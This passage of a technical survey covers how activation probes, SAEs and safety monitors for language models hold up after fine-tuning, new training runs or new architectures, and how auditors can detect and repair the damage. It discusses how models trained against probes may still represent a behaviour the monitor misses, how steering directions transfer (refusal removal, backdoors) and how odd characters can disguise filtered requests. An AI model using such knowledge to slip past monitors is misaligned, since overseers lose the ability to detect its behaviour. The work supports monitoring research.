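The matching between two models' units can also come from the models' history. If both models started from the same weights, their units started with the same numbering. The developer can record any relabelling made since then and apply it exactly, and saved checkpoints let an auditor follow the units in small steps through training. Only the developer is likely to have these records, so an outside auditor would need to ask for them.

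With three or more models, an auditor can also check the pairings against each other. A label carried from model A to B, then to C and back to A, should return to the unit where it started. Sweeney proves that a single consistent labelling of all the models exists exactly when every such loop returns every label to its starting unit. If a loop fails, at least one pairing is wrong. Passing the test proves much less, because pairing units by their original numbers passes for any three models of the same width, even if they have nothing in common.

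## Whether features and monitors stay in place after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning seldom moves a residual-stream coordinate to a new position, so an auditor can usually match coordinates between the original and fine-tuned models by index. Monitors that read those coordinates still often perform worse after fine-tuning.

### Most coordinates keep their numbers

Sweeney used absolute correlation to match coordinates between published models that share a base, and counted how many the matching left in place. It left 96.2% in place between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version. It left 100% in place between each of three small models and its instruction-tuned version, and between TinyLlama and each of two versions trained further, one on mathematics and code and the other on Chinese text.

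Some of the remaining 3.8% may not have moved either. Matching real checkpoints takes a lot of text. A pairing fitted on 39 tokens agreed with one fitted on 36,010 tokens for only 5.7% of coordinates, while one fitted on 27,044 tokens agreed for 93.6%. The apparent sign flips were also unreliable. The matching flipped 29 coordinates on one text collection, but no flip recurred on all four collections that Sweeney tried. An auditor who matches two versions on a few prompts will probably conclude that some coordinates moved when they did not.

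Inherited coordinate numbering can also reveal a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5, and all of its coordinates were in the same place as in that model. The share fell to 91.5% when it was compared with that version's closest sibling and to 0.2% when it was compared with the older Qwen2. An outside auditor could use this to check a developer's account of a model's origin.

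Sweeney tested whether the original numbers are good enough in practice by training an SAE on base Qwen2.5-1.5B and applying it to the mathematics version. The error is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

| How the coordinates were matched | Error |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.673 |
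| Fitted reordering | 0.817 |
| Fitted reordering with signs | 0.942 |
| Fitted rotation | 1.115 |

The old SAE reconstructed activations worse with every fitted map than with no map. Fitting minimises the mismatch between the two models' activations, which doesn't guarantee that the old SAE will reconstruct them better. Even without a map, its error was about twice the 0.329 of a new SAE trained on the mathematics version, so the old dictionary described the activations poorly even though the coordinates had stayed in place.

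Adapters transferred much better in one direction than the other. Sweeney trained an adapter on the mathematics version to classify film reviews, then moved it to the base model, keeping the original numbering. This raised the base model's accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844, and a fitted reordering classified only one more review correctly. Moving an adapter from the base model to the mathematics version raised accuracy only from 0.630 to 0.654, and no fitted map did better.

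### Following coordinates through a training run

If an auditor has many checkpoints, matching each one to the next should be easier than matching the first to the last, because little changes in between. Sweeney tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning each nine times on three datasets with three random seeds. Before each run, Sweeney relabelled the coordinates at random and recorded the relabelling. The task was then to work out which coordinates correspond in two finished runs. Chained matching pairs checkpoints two steps apart and combines all the pairings through the shared base. Endpoint matching pairs the two final checkpoints directly. These are the average percentages of coordinates recovered over 18 pairs of runs:

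| Method | Qwen, 200 steps | Qwen, 1,500 steps | Llama, 200 steps | Llama, 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded starting map | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chained matching | 96.2 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 66.9 |
| Endpoint matching | 61.3 | 60.3 | 70.8 | 70.3 |

The 100% score follows from the set-up, because nothing relabelled the coordinates after the start and Sweeney therefore counts the recorded map as the correct answer. The score doesn't rule out that two coordinates exchanged roles during training, and Sweeney says that no theorem does either. But a developer who keeps a record of relabellings doesn't need to estimate them.

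Chained matching did worse than endpoint matching on the longer Llama runs because errors accumulate. If each of 750 links independently placed 99.99% of the coordinates correctly, the whole chain would place about 93% correctly. The actual errors were more concentrated. In the worst Llama run, 728 of the 750 links were perfect, but two links six steps apart misplaced 1,901 and 2,017 of the 2,048 coordinates, and those errors carried over to every later checkpoint. Recovery in that run fell from 82.8% after 200 steps to 0.3% after 1,500. An auditor could catch such a link, since two steps of fine-tuning are very unlikely to rearrange more than 90% of a layer.

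Endpoint matching may also work better than the results in the table, because these experiments used only about 500 tokens per match. On one pair of Qwen runs, it recovered 41% of the coordinates with 270 tokens and 99.4% with 7,873. Running more text through two models is much easier than saving hundreds of checkpoints.

MLP hidden units were harder to follow than residual coordinates. Within single Qwen runs of 1,500 steps, chained matching recovered 72.6% of the hidden units on average, compared with 95.3% of residual coordinates. In one run it recovered only 13.3% of the hidden units.

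### Stable numbers, unstable readings

Matching leaves a coordinate in place if it resembles its earlier version more than it resembles any other coordinate, even if the resemblance is weak. In the comparison where 96.2% of coordinates stayed in place, the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.300, so a typical coordinate shared 9% of its variance with its counterpart. In the two TinyLlama comparisons, the average correlations were 0.87 and 0.82.

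Even correlations close to 1 don't protect a probe that reads many units. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and an update subtracts 2% of their total from each one:

yⱼ = xⱼ − 0.02 Σ xᵢ

Each new unit has a correlation of 0.98 with its old self and of −0.02 with every other old unit, so any matching method leaves all 100 in place. Now take a probe that adds up all the units. Its new score is

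Σ yⱼ = Σ xⱼ − 100 × 0.02 Σ xᵢ = −Σ xⱼ,

exactly the negative of the old one. The change in each unit is tiny, but all the changes line up with the probe's direction and add together. This particular update is a reflection, so a Procrustes map would find it and undo it.

### How often monitors go stale

The broadest test on real updates is *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, in which Duan fitted linear probes to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept the probes fixed while the models were updated. The probes used activations from six layers to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe.

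Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Three were adapters, trained for general instructions, for safety and for removing personal information, and three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was a safety adapter trained on a quantized model.

Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A "big drop" is a loss of at least 0.05, and a probe counts as unusable if its AUC falls below 0.70. Across 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and seed, the type of update mattered most:

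| Update | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter on a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The two ways of applying an adapter did almost identical damage, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the developer serves the model.

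The monitors also differed a great deal. The last column gives the median change in the share of positive examples caught when the false alarm rate is 1%:

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
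| Unsafe or only apparently unsafe | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

A third of these comparisons involve quantization, so the rates after fine-tuning alone are higher. The high-stakes monitor shows why AUC can be too reassuring. It lost only 0.014 of AUC in the median case, yet caught 11.7 points fewer positive examples at the strict setting a deployed filter would need. (Duan built its examples from templates, so the exact figure may not carry over to real conversations.)

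Changing a behaviour did not necessarily degrade the monitor for it. The last monitor still worked well even though several updates trained the models on safety and refusal. The monitor for personal information did worst, and two of the updates had trained the models to handle such information differently. Duan suggests that this monitor may also depend on narrow details, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than broad concepts such as harmfulness.

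Duan then tried to predict the damage using information a developer has before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two classes in the old activations. For a family of updates left out of the fitting, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for simple averages from past updates. The advantage was much smaller for a model left out of the fitting (0.67 compared with 0.64), and the study had only two models. Such predictions can help an auditor choose which monitors to test first, but they do not replace the tests, as Duan stresses.

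### Mapping new activations back to old ones

The damage can often be repaired without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the unchanged probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 combinations, 105 needed no repair, and the map repaired all the other 111. Random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the models.

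A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but the repairs came close to full recovery. For personal information, the best AUC after repair was 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. In a separate check, new probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the models still contained nearly all of the information.

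AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so these tests cannot show whether the old alarm threshold still works for the repaired probe. Duan found that no repair required recalibration, but a monitor that needed only a new threshold would not have counted as damaged.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found much faster decay: probe accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training for all three seeds. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations then restored the original accuracy in all nine cases, which appear to be the three aged probes and six transfers between models trained from different seeds.

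Dingeto examined three of the cases more closely, only one of which was a later checkpoint of the same model. A rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it required a map that also stretches or skews the space, though only along 16 to 64 directions. These results agree with Sweeney's finding that a fitted rotation didn't rescue the old SAE. They also suggest that an auditor who tries only a Procrustes map may wrongly conclude that information has disappeared.

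Dingeto doesn't name the models in this experiment, but the number of seeds matches the paper's small test models (eight-layer transformers of width 256, trained from scratch on made-up stories) rather than Pythia-160M, the pretrained model it also uses. Related runs of the small models lasted 3,000 steps, so another 1,500 could be a large part of a model's training. Sweeney's 1,500 steps, by contrast, were a light adjustment to a finished model.

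Dingeto used about 27 pairs of activations per unit, if the experiment used the small models. At the same ratio, a layer of 4,096 units would need about 112,000 pairs. Every token supplies one pair, so a few hundred long documents would be enough. Access to the old model is the harder requirement, because a developer who has deleted it can no longer produce pairs and must refit the probe on labelled examples.

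A monitor's accuracy can fall after fine-tuning because the model itself has changed. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, gave models hidden behaviours by training them on synthetic documents that describe an alternative reality. They fitted truth probes to the original models and used them to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. But the model had also started giving wrong answers about what is real. It gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. The probe may have been correctly reading a model that had become worse at telling fact from fiction. An auditor should check the model's answers before repairing such a probe, because a repair could hide the change.

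### Old SAE dictionaries on new models

An SAE has thousands of directions that can drift, which makes it a sensitive test of what an update changed. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared the activations before and after. The cosine between the old and new activation vectors stayed at 0.96 or above. The cosine between the latents of an SAE trained on the original model fell much further, especially in later layers:

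| Fine-tuning task | Measured on | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | Activations | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Logical inference | SAE latents | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Refusing harmful requests | Activations | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Refusing harmful requests | SAE latents | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |

A large component that never changes can keep the cosine between activations high. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, although the feature in the second position has vanished and a new one has appeared in the third. If we subtract the constant (100, 0, 0) from both, the cosine drops to 0. Chopra's SAEs subtract a similar constant before they compute their latents.

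The latents may exaggerate how much fine-tuning changed the model. If a latent has a threshold of 1, an input that falls from 1.05 to 0.95 turns it off, though the model has barely changed. Li saw a similar effect in SAEs retrained with a new seed. A low cosine between latents is therefore a reason to examine the monitored latent's input, but it is not yet evidence that the feature is gone.

Reconstruction error is the more usual test of an old dictionary. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP for classification and applied an SAE trained on the original. "Latents kept" is the share of the original latents that the SAE still finds in the new model:

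| Fine-tuning | Reconstruction error | Latents kept | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary, then averaged with the original weights | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| With a penalty on changing the activations | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old dictionary did worse than guessing the average. The last row is more troubling for an auditor because a third of the latents differed even though the model had hardly changed by reconstruction error and CKA. In response, Morelli and colleagues designed a training penalty that discourages the model from activating latents that were previously inactive on the same image. This would also make an old monitor easier to keep.

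An SAE can reconstruct a model's activations almost perfectly even after pruning has broken the model. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied Google's published SAE for Gemma 3 1B to pruned versions of the model. Deleting half the weights with a method called Wanda raised the reconstruction error from 0.011 to 0.024. They conclude that developers can keep using existing SAEs at that level of pruning. But the same pruning raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 64 to 34,020.

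Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and found that rare latents were the most likely to have a counterpart. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents had a counterpart, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. This would help safety monitors, which often look for rare events, but the result may depend on the random seed. The comparisons before and after pruning appear to use a single seed, and SAEs trained with different seeds on the same model shared at most 4% of their latents. Rare latents receive few updates in training, so they may match because both copies stayed close to the same starting point. When Song and colleagues compared latents across different seeds, the rare ones matched worst.

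Survival was also a poor indicator of importance. When Borobia and colleagues ablated the 100 best-matched latents and the 100 worst-matched, the two ablations had about the same effect on the model's output.

Fine-tuning on one subject may leave most latents largely unchanged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and found that 100 latents accounted for 25% of the total change. Removing the most changed latents quickly lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics, while removing random ones did not. They could also identify many of these latents in advance by putting worked solutions in the original model's prompt and recording which latents changed. Of the 100 that changed most, 57 were also among the top 100 after fine-tuning. A developer could use this method to check whether a planned update is likely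 to change a monitored latent.

However, the other 75% of the change was spread over the rest of the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues also assume, citing earlier work, that each latent still represents the same concept after fine-tuning, which is what an auditor needs to establish.

Retraining or adapting the dictionary doesn't settle that either. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studies models trained on their own outputs. It shows, in a simplified linear setting, that a frozen dictionary reconstructs activations less well as their main directions move, and that adapting the dictionary can remove this loss. But good reconstruction after adaptation doesn't guarantee anything about how the individual features are organised.

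### What makes drift mild or severe

How much a model's activations drift depends a good deal on the purpose of the update. Quantization is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and in practice it mostly preserves the activations behind them. Fine-tuning has no such constraint, but the activations drift less when developers add one, as Morelli and colleagues did by penalizing changes to them.

Drift generally increases with more training. In Chopra's runs, the cosine similarity between latents in the last measured layer fell at every checkpoint. Depth also matters, but less consistently. Chopra found the largest changes in later layers, while Duan found damage at most depths, and the adapter on a quantized model did the most harm in the middle layers.

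Larger models may be more stable. The training that cut the truth probes' AUC to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B. This is a single comparison between two model families, so size may not be the reason. Nutter and colleagues also trained the adapter on the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model. On Qwen3-14B, the truth probes then had an AUC of 0.75 instead of 0.65.

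Probes can still work after a model has been trained extensively. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes still work after distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, even though the representations have rotated. It also cites an earlier study in which probes trained on base models often worked on the instruction-tuned versions.

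The damage to a probe depends more on whether the activations move along the direction it reads than on how far they move. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues added artificial disturbances to the inputs of a safety classifier. A disturbance equivalent to about 1° cut its AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, or chance. Real fine-tuning turned the activations by about 11–16° in the last layer that Chopra measured, yet more than half of Duan's probes lost less than 0.05 after an ordinary adapter update, so artificial disturbances probably exaggerate the danger. But Sahoo and colleagues also found that the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14% and that 72% of its errors were made with high confidence, so a developer who watches only a monitor's confidence may not notice that it has failed.

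### Telling four kinds of change apart

When a monitor's readings change after an update, four different things may have happened, and each calls for a different response.

| Change | How an auditor can detect it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled unit | Matching finds an almost identical unit in another position or with the opposite sign | Reorder the probe's coefficients and correct their signs |
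| Drifted direction | The old probe ranks examples worse, but a new probe at the same layer ranks them well | Affine map from paired inputs, or a new probe |
| Shifted threshold | The old probe ranks examples as well as before, but the number of false alarms changes | New threshold |
| Lost information | A new probe fails too | None at that layer |

Sweeney's results suggest that relabelling is the least likely explanation for a monitor's failure after ordinary fine-tuning. An auditor should suspect it when a monitor fails suddenly after someone has compressed, converted or merged the model.

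A shifted threshold is the easiest problem to repair. If an update adds 2 to every score, the ranking of the examples stays the same, but an alarm set at 2.5 now goes off for anything that used to score above 0.5. Shire and Kim's frozen probe had this kind of problem. The developer can choose a new threshold using only benign prompts, but the false-alarm rate may miss its target. When *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) did this for fine-tuned models with a target of 5%, the false-alarm rate on new benign prompts was between 4% and 9%.

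An affine map can correct relabelling, drift and shifts together, but simpler repairs are worth trying first because they need less data. If a new threshold is enough, the auditor also knows that the monitored direction still ranks examples as it did before fine-tuning.

No map between representations can restore information that has been lost. In Dingeto's experiment with Pythia-160M, for example, an extra training objective made certain words in the preceding text easy to read from the activations, and new probes detected them with an AUC of 0.98–0.99. Dingeto then continued training without that objective. New probes fitted at each stage fell to an AUC of 0.83–0.85 after 250 steps and 0.79–0.81 after 2,000, close to the level of a model never trained with the objective. Applying the objective at every tenth step kept the AUC at 0.85–0.90. A developer who needs a particular feature to stay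 readable may therefore have to keep training for it.

A model may lose readable information without any change in its behaviour. In another of Dingeto's experiments, a training objective removed readable information from the small models without making them worse at predicting text, so ordinary performance tests would have missed the change.

When a linear probe fails, the information may still be in another layer, or in the same layer in a form that no single direction captures. The auditor can test probes at other layers, or a small nonlinear classifier, before abandoning the monitor.

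The diagnosis is hardest when the developer has trained the model against the monitor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probe scores as a training signal to make models safer and more honest, with the probes either frozen or continuously updated. If a frozen probe's score falls during training, the model may have stopped the behaviour, or it may still represent it along a direction the probe doesn't measure. An auditor can tell these cases apart by testing the behaviour directly and fitting a new probe to labelled examples from the trained model.

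## Whether features can be followed into a new training run or architecture

A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so most of its coordinates keep the same indices. This correspondence is lost when a model is trained from scratch, even with the same architecture. To keep using a monitor that relies on a particular feature, an auditor has to find that feature again in the new network, where it may not exist.

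### Separate runs of the same design

Sweeney compared three pairs of models that share a design but come from separate training runs: Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 at two sizes, and an older and a newer TinyLlama. Because a matching algorithm pairs every coordinate, even one with no real counterpart, Sweeney repeated the matching on encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and programming tasks, and kept only coordinates that got the same partner and the same sign every time. For the larger Qwen models, coordinates in the count below also had to get the same result on a second set of articles.

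| Models | Coordinates | Stable pairs | Share | Pairs with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 896 | 28 | 3.1% | 10 |
| Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1,536 | 15 | 1.0% | 6 |
| TinyLlama, old and new | 2,048 | 10 | 0.5% | 3 |

The few stable pairs are unlikely to be due to chance. If the algorithm chose partners and signs at random on each kind of text, we would expect 896 × (1/896)² × (1/2)², or about 0.0003, stable pairs between the smallest models. But a probe needs far more coordinates than these pairs provide. If a probe weights all 896 coordinates equally and we delete every coefficient outside the 28 stable pairs, the remaining vector has a cosine similarity of only √(28/896), or about 0.18, with the original.

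The opposite signs needed a separate test, because matching on shuffled text also makes about half the signs negative. Sweeney added eight standard deviations to a coordinate in one model and did the same to its partner in the other, reversing the direction where the fitted sign was negative. The score is the correlation between the resulting changes in the two models' outputs. These are the averages for the pairs with opposite signs:

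| Change to the second model | Qwen, 0.5B | Qwen, 1.5B | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, with the fitted sign | 0.185 | 0.189 | 0.169 |
| Partner, with the sign ignored | −0.010 | −0.021 | −0.051 |
| Random coordinate | 0.022 | −0.011 | 0.002 |

The fitted sign did better on all 19 pairs, so the signs are real. But the correlations are small, even though these are the best-matched coordinates in the network. At a correlation of 0.19, the changes in one model's outputs account for less than 4% of the variance in the other's.

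Even that figure may only partly reflect the coordinate's normal role. With a push of two standard deviations, the smaller Qwen pair scored 0.132 with the sign and −0.112 without it. These scores are nearly opposite, as we would expect if reversing a push reversed its effect. At eight standard deviations, the scores are no longer nearly opposite, so some of the shared effect there doesn't depend on which way the coordinate moves.

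Sweeney also fitted maps between all the coordinates of the 1.5B models, using about 70,000 tokens, and tested them on the same number of new tokens. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the map does no better than always predicting the average.

| Map | R² on new text |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | −0.971 |
| Reordering | −0.742 |
| Reordering with signs | −0.722 |
| Rotation | 0.146 |
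| Ridge regression (a linear map with a penalty on large coefficients) | 0.467 |

The negative scores are partly due to scale. Sweeney first gave every coordinate the same variance, so a one-to-one map whose pairs have an average correlation of r scores about 2r − 1, which is negative when r is below 0.5. The score of −0.722 implies an average correlation of about 0.14. Shrinking all the predictions by the best common factor would raise that score to r², or about 0.02, and would raise the rotation's score to about 0.33. So the two models share a good deal of linear structure, but almost none of it matches coordinate by coordinate.

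Even ridge regression leaves more than half the variance unexplained. These models have the same width, depth and developer, so this is close to the easiest case of a new training run.

### What a new architecture breaks

A new architecture may change the width, the number of layers and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. Each change causes different trouble:

| Change | Weight matching | Activation matching | Optimal transport |
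|---|---|---|---|
| Width | The lists of weights have different lengths, so their products are undefined | Works, but leaves some units without a partner | Works, but splits some units only because the masses don't divide evenly |
| Depth | Nothing determines which layers to compare | Somebody has to choose the layers | Multi-level transport can match layers as well |
| Tokeniser | The two models no longer share the input weights that anchor the pairing | Correlations need aligned tokens first | The usual costs need aligned tokens too |

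Normalisation can also differ between models. Adding the same amount to every coordinate affects the later layers of an RMSNorm model but not those of a LayerNorm model, so two coordinates may correlate because of a component that only one of the models uses. The permitted sign flips differ too, although this matters less among recent open models, most of which use RMSNorm.

Matching dimensions don't make two models compatible. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 residual coordinates, so a probe fitted to one runs on the other without an error. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that safety probes moved this way had an average AUC of 0.497, no better than chance.

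The same study tried "anchored" probes, whose inputs are the similarities between an activation and the same model's activations on 600 fixed tokens. This lets a probe use the same kind of input for both models, even though they share no coordinates. Anchoring greatly improved results for three of the four combinations of dataset and direction. The fourth, from Mistral to Llama on the BeaverTails dataset, had an AUC of 0.429, worse than chance. The method gives an auditor no way to tell in advance which combination will fail.

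### Lining up the tokens

Most methods for comparing different architectures still need paired activations. If one model's tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and the other's splits it into "198" and "9", someone has to decide which activations to pair.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, align tokens by the text they represent. Their procedure moves through both token sequences at once. If the next two tokens spell the same text, it pairs them. If not, it extends whichever side is shorter until the texts match, then pairs the last token on each side. In the example, "1989" is paired with "9" because by then the second model has processed the whole number.

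The procedure worked on more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts for both pairs of models studied. Most failures involved curly quotation marks, emoji or other unusual characters. When the procedure can't recover, it discards the rest of the text. This matters for safety because people trying to get past a filter may disguise their requests with such characters.

It also skips special tokens, including those that mark the end of a user's message. The refusal direction that Sweeney replicated came from the tokens that close the user's instruction, so a monitor that uses such a direction could lose the positions it depends on.

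### Crosscoders across architectures

A crosscoder has a separate decoder for each model, so the models' widths needn't match. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply one to models with different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained on outputs of its R1 model. Each comparison used 100 million aligned activation pairs from the middle layers.

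Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the latents for each model and prevented them from reconstructing the other, to counter the usual bias toward shared latents. On artificial data with 102 exclusive concepts among 2,048, this "dedicated feature crosscoder" recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually produced more false positives. They consider this acceptable for an audit because later tests can remove false positives but can't recover missed features.

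The method found a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent made Qwen produce propaganda, while weakening it led to a more truthful answer. In Llama, the method found a latent for claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

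GPT-OSS-20B had a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter sandwich on copyright grounds. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented the text it was asked to quote.

To check that a latent was exclusive to one model, the researchers fitted an affine map between the two models without using the crosscoder, used the map to transfer the latent's direction to the other model, and steered both models. A language model rated how similar the effects were, and the least similar pairs got the maximum exclusivity score of 5. The political and copyright latents all scored 5, but so did Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap years and the Django programming framework. Qwen can surely represent winter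 weather, so a score of 5 may mean only that the affine map failed to carry the direction across.

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that when a feature is "exclusive" to one model, the other model lacks that representation but does not necessarily lack the concept. This matters particularly for safety features. They had a language model flag potentially important latents, and it flagged 251 in Qwen's exclusive set and 351 in Llama's. Of these, 51 in Qwen and 35 in Llama concerned cybersecurity and hacking, and both sets also contained latents for violence, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safeguards. The two models refused requests of these kinds in similar ways.

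An auditor who wants to move a hacking monitor from Llama to Qwen could therefore wrongly conclude from the crosscoder that the Llama latent has no counterpart, even though Qwen's exclusive set contains a very similar one. This error is more likely because the design reserves about 6,550 latents for each model, however few real differences there are.

The results also vary with the random seed. In the three runs of the 5% design, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, the American superiority latent twice, and a Falun Gong latent once. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen, to be followed by other tests. It is clearly suited to screening for unexpected differences, but much less suited to establishing that a particular feature is absent.

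### Stitching models from the same family

A map between two models can also transfer a probe or a steering vector from one to the other. Checking whether the probe or vector still works in the second model is a more direct test than measuring similarity. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this on small and large models from the same family. They trained two affine maps together, one in each direction, with a penalty when applying both failed to return the original activations.

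In one test, the early layers of one model were run, and their activations were mapped into a second model, which finished the computation. A hybrid of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium had a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The later layers could evidently use the mapped activations, though the hybrid did no better than the small model. Going from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B worked less well, with a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the original models.

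Dense probes transferred well between models. A probe fitted to Pythia-70M was about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia-160M as a probe fitted directly to the larger model. A transferred SAE did better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the target model, partly because the models differ in width. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium's has 1,024, so an SAE transferred from small to medium can't detect anything that lies only in the remaining 256 dimensions.

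Transfer success varied widely around the averages, which should worry an auditor. Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors that make Gemma answer in a particular language. Some worked about as well as the target model's own vectors and others hardly worked at all, with better results for more common languages. SAE features showed a similar split. The researchers had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They classified features that stayed active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic features, which would include one for hacking requests, tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

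The role of one structural feature also changed in the transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, it increased a later head's attention to the start of the text, which largely switches the head off. In GPT-2 medium, it still did this for one head but had the opposite effect elsewhere in the network.

### Steering across families

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, transferred steering vectors between models across experiments with the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Some vectors removed backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and others controlled the refusal of harmful prompts. The transferred vectors changed the outputs in predictable ways. The researchers also proposed a harder test, in which fine-tuning ties useful knowledge to a backdoor and the intervention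 has to separate the two. A map between models that doesn't keep neighbouring directions distinct could fail this test even if it passed the simpler ones.

Jiralerspong and Bricken moved vectors for sycophancy, malice and hallucination from Llama to Qwen through their crosscoder. For each vector, they took the ten shared latents closest to it in Llama and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, weighted by closeness. The sycophancy vector made both models flatter the user in much the same way, but no latent had a cosine above 0.38 with it, and the ten used to transfer it included latents for business letters and marketing. Similar behaviour after steering therefore doesn't require a matching feature in the second model. The malice vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative. These behaviours are related but would need different monitors.

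How well a feature transfers between models can depend heavily on which layers are paired. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) moved a refusal-steering direction from Llama-3.2-1B into larger models and measured how often they then complied with harmful requests, with more compliance meaning better transfer.

| Target model | Learned layer map | Layers at the same relative depth | Layers chosen by CKA | HOT |
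|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.1 | 2.3 | 50.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 2.4 | 57.9 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.4 | 51.8 | 42.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.6 | 2.5 | 38.7 | 0.0 |

The learned map worked very well within the Llama family and poorly outside it, where its results also varied widely between runs (the standard deviation was 15 points for the smaller Qwen model). Pairing layers by relative depth, the obvious default, failed in three cases but beat the other methods shown here in the fourth. An auditor who tried only one method and saw no effect would therefore have little reason to conclude that the target lacks the feature.

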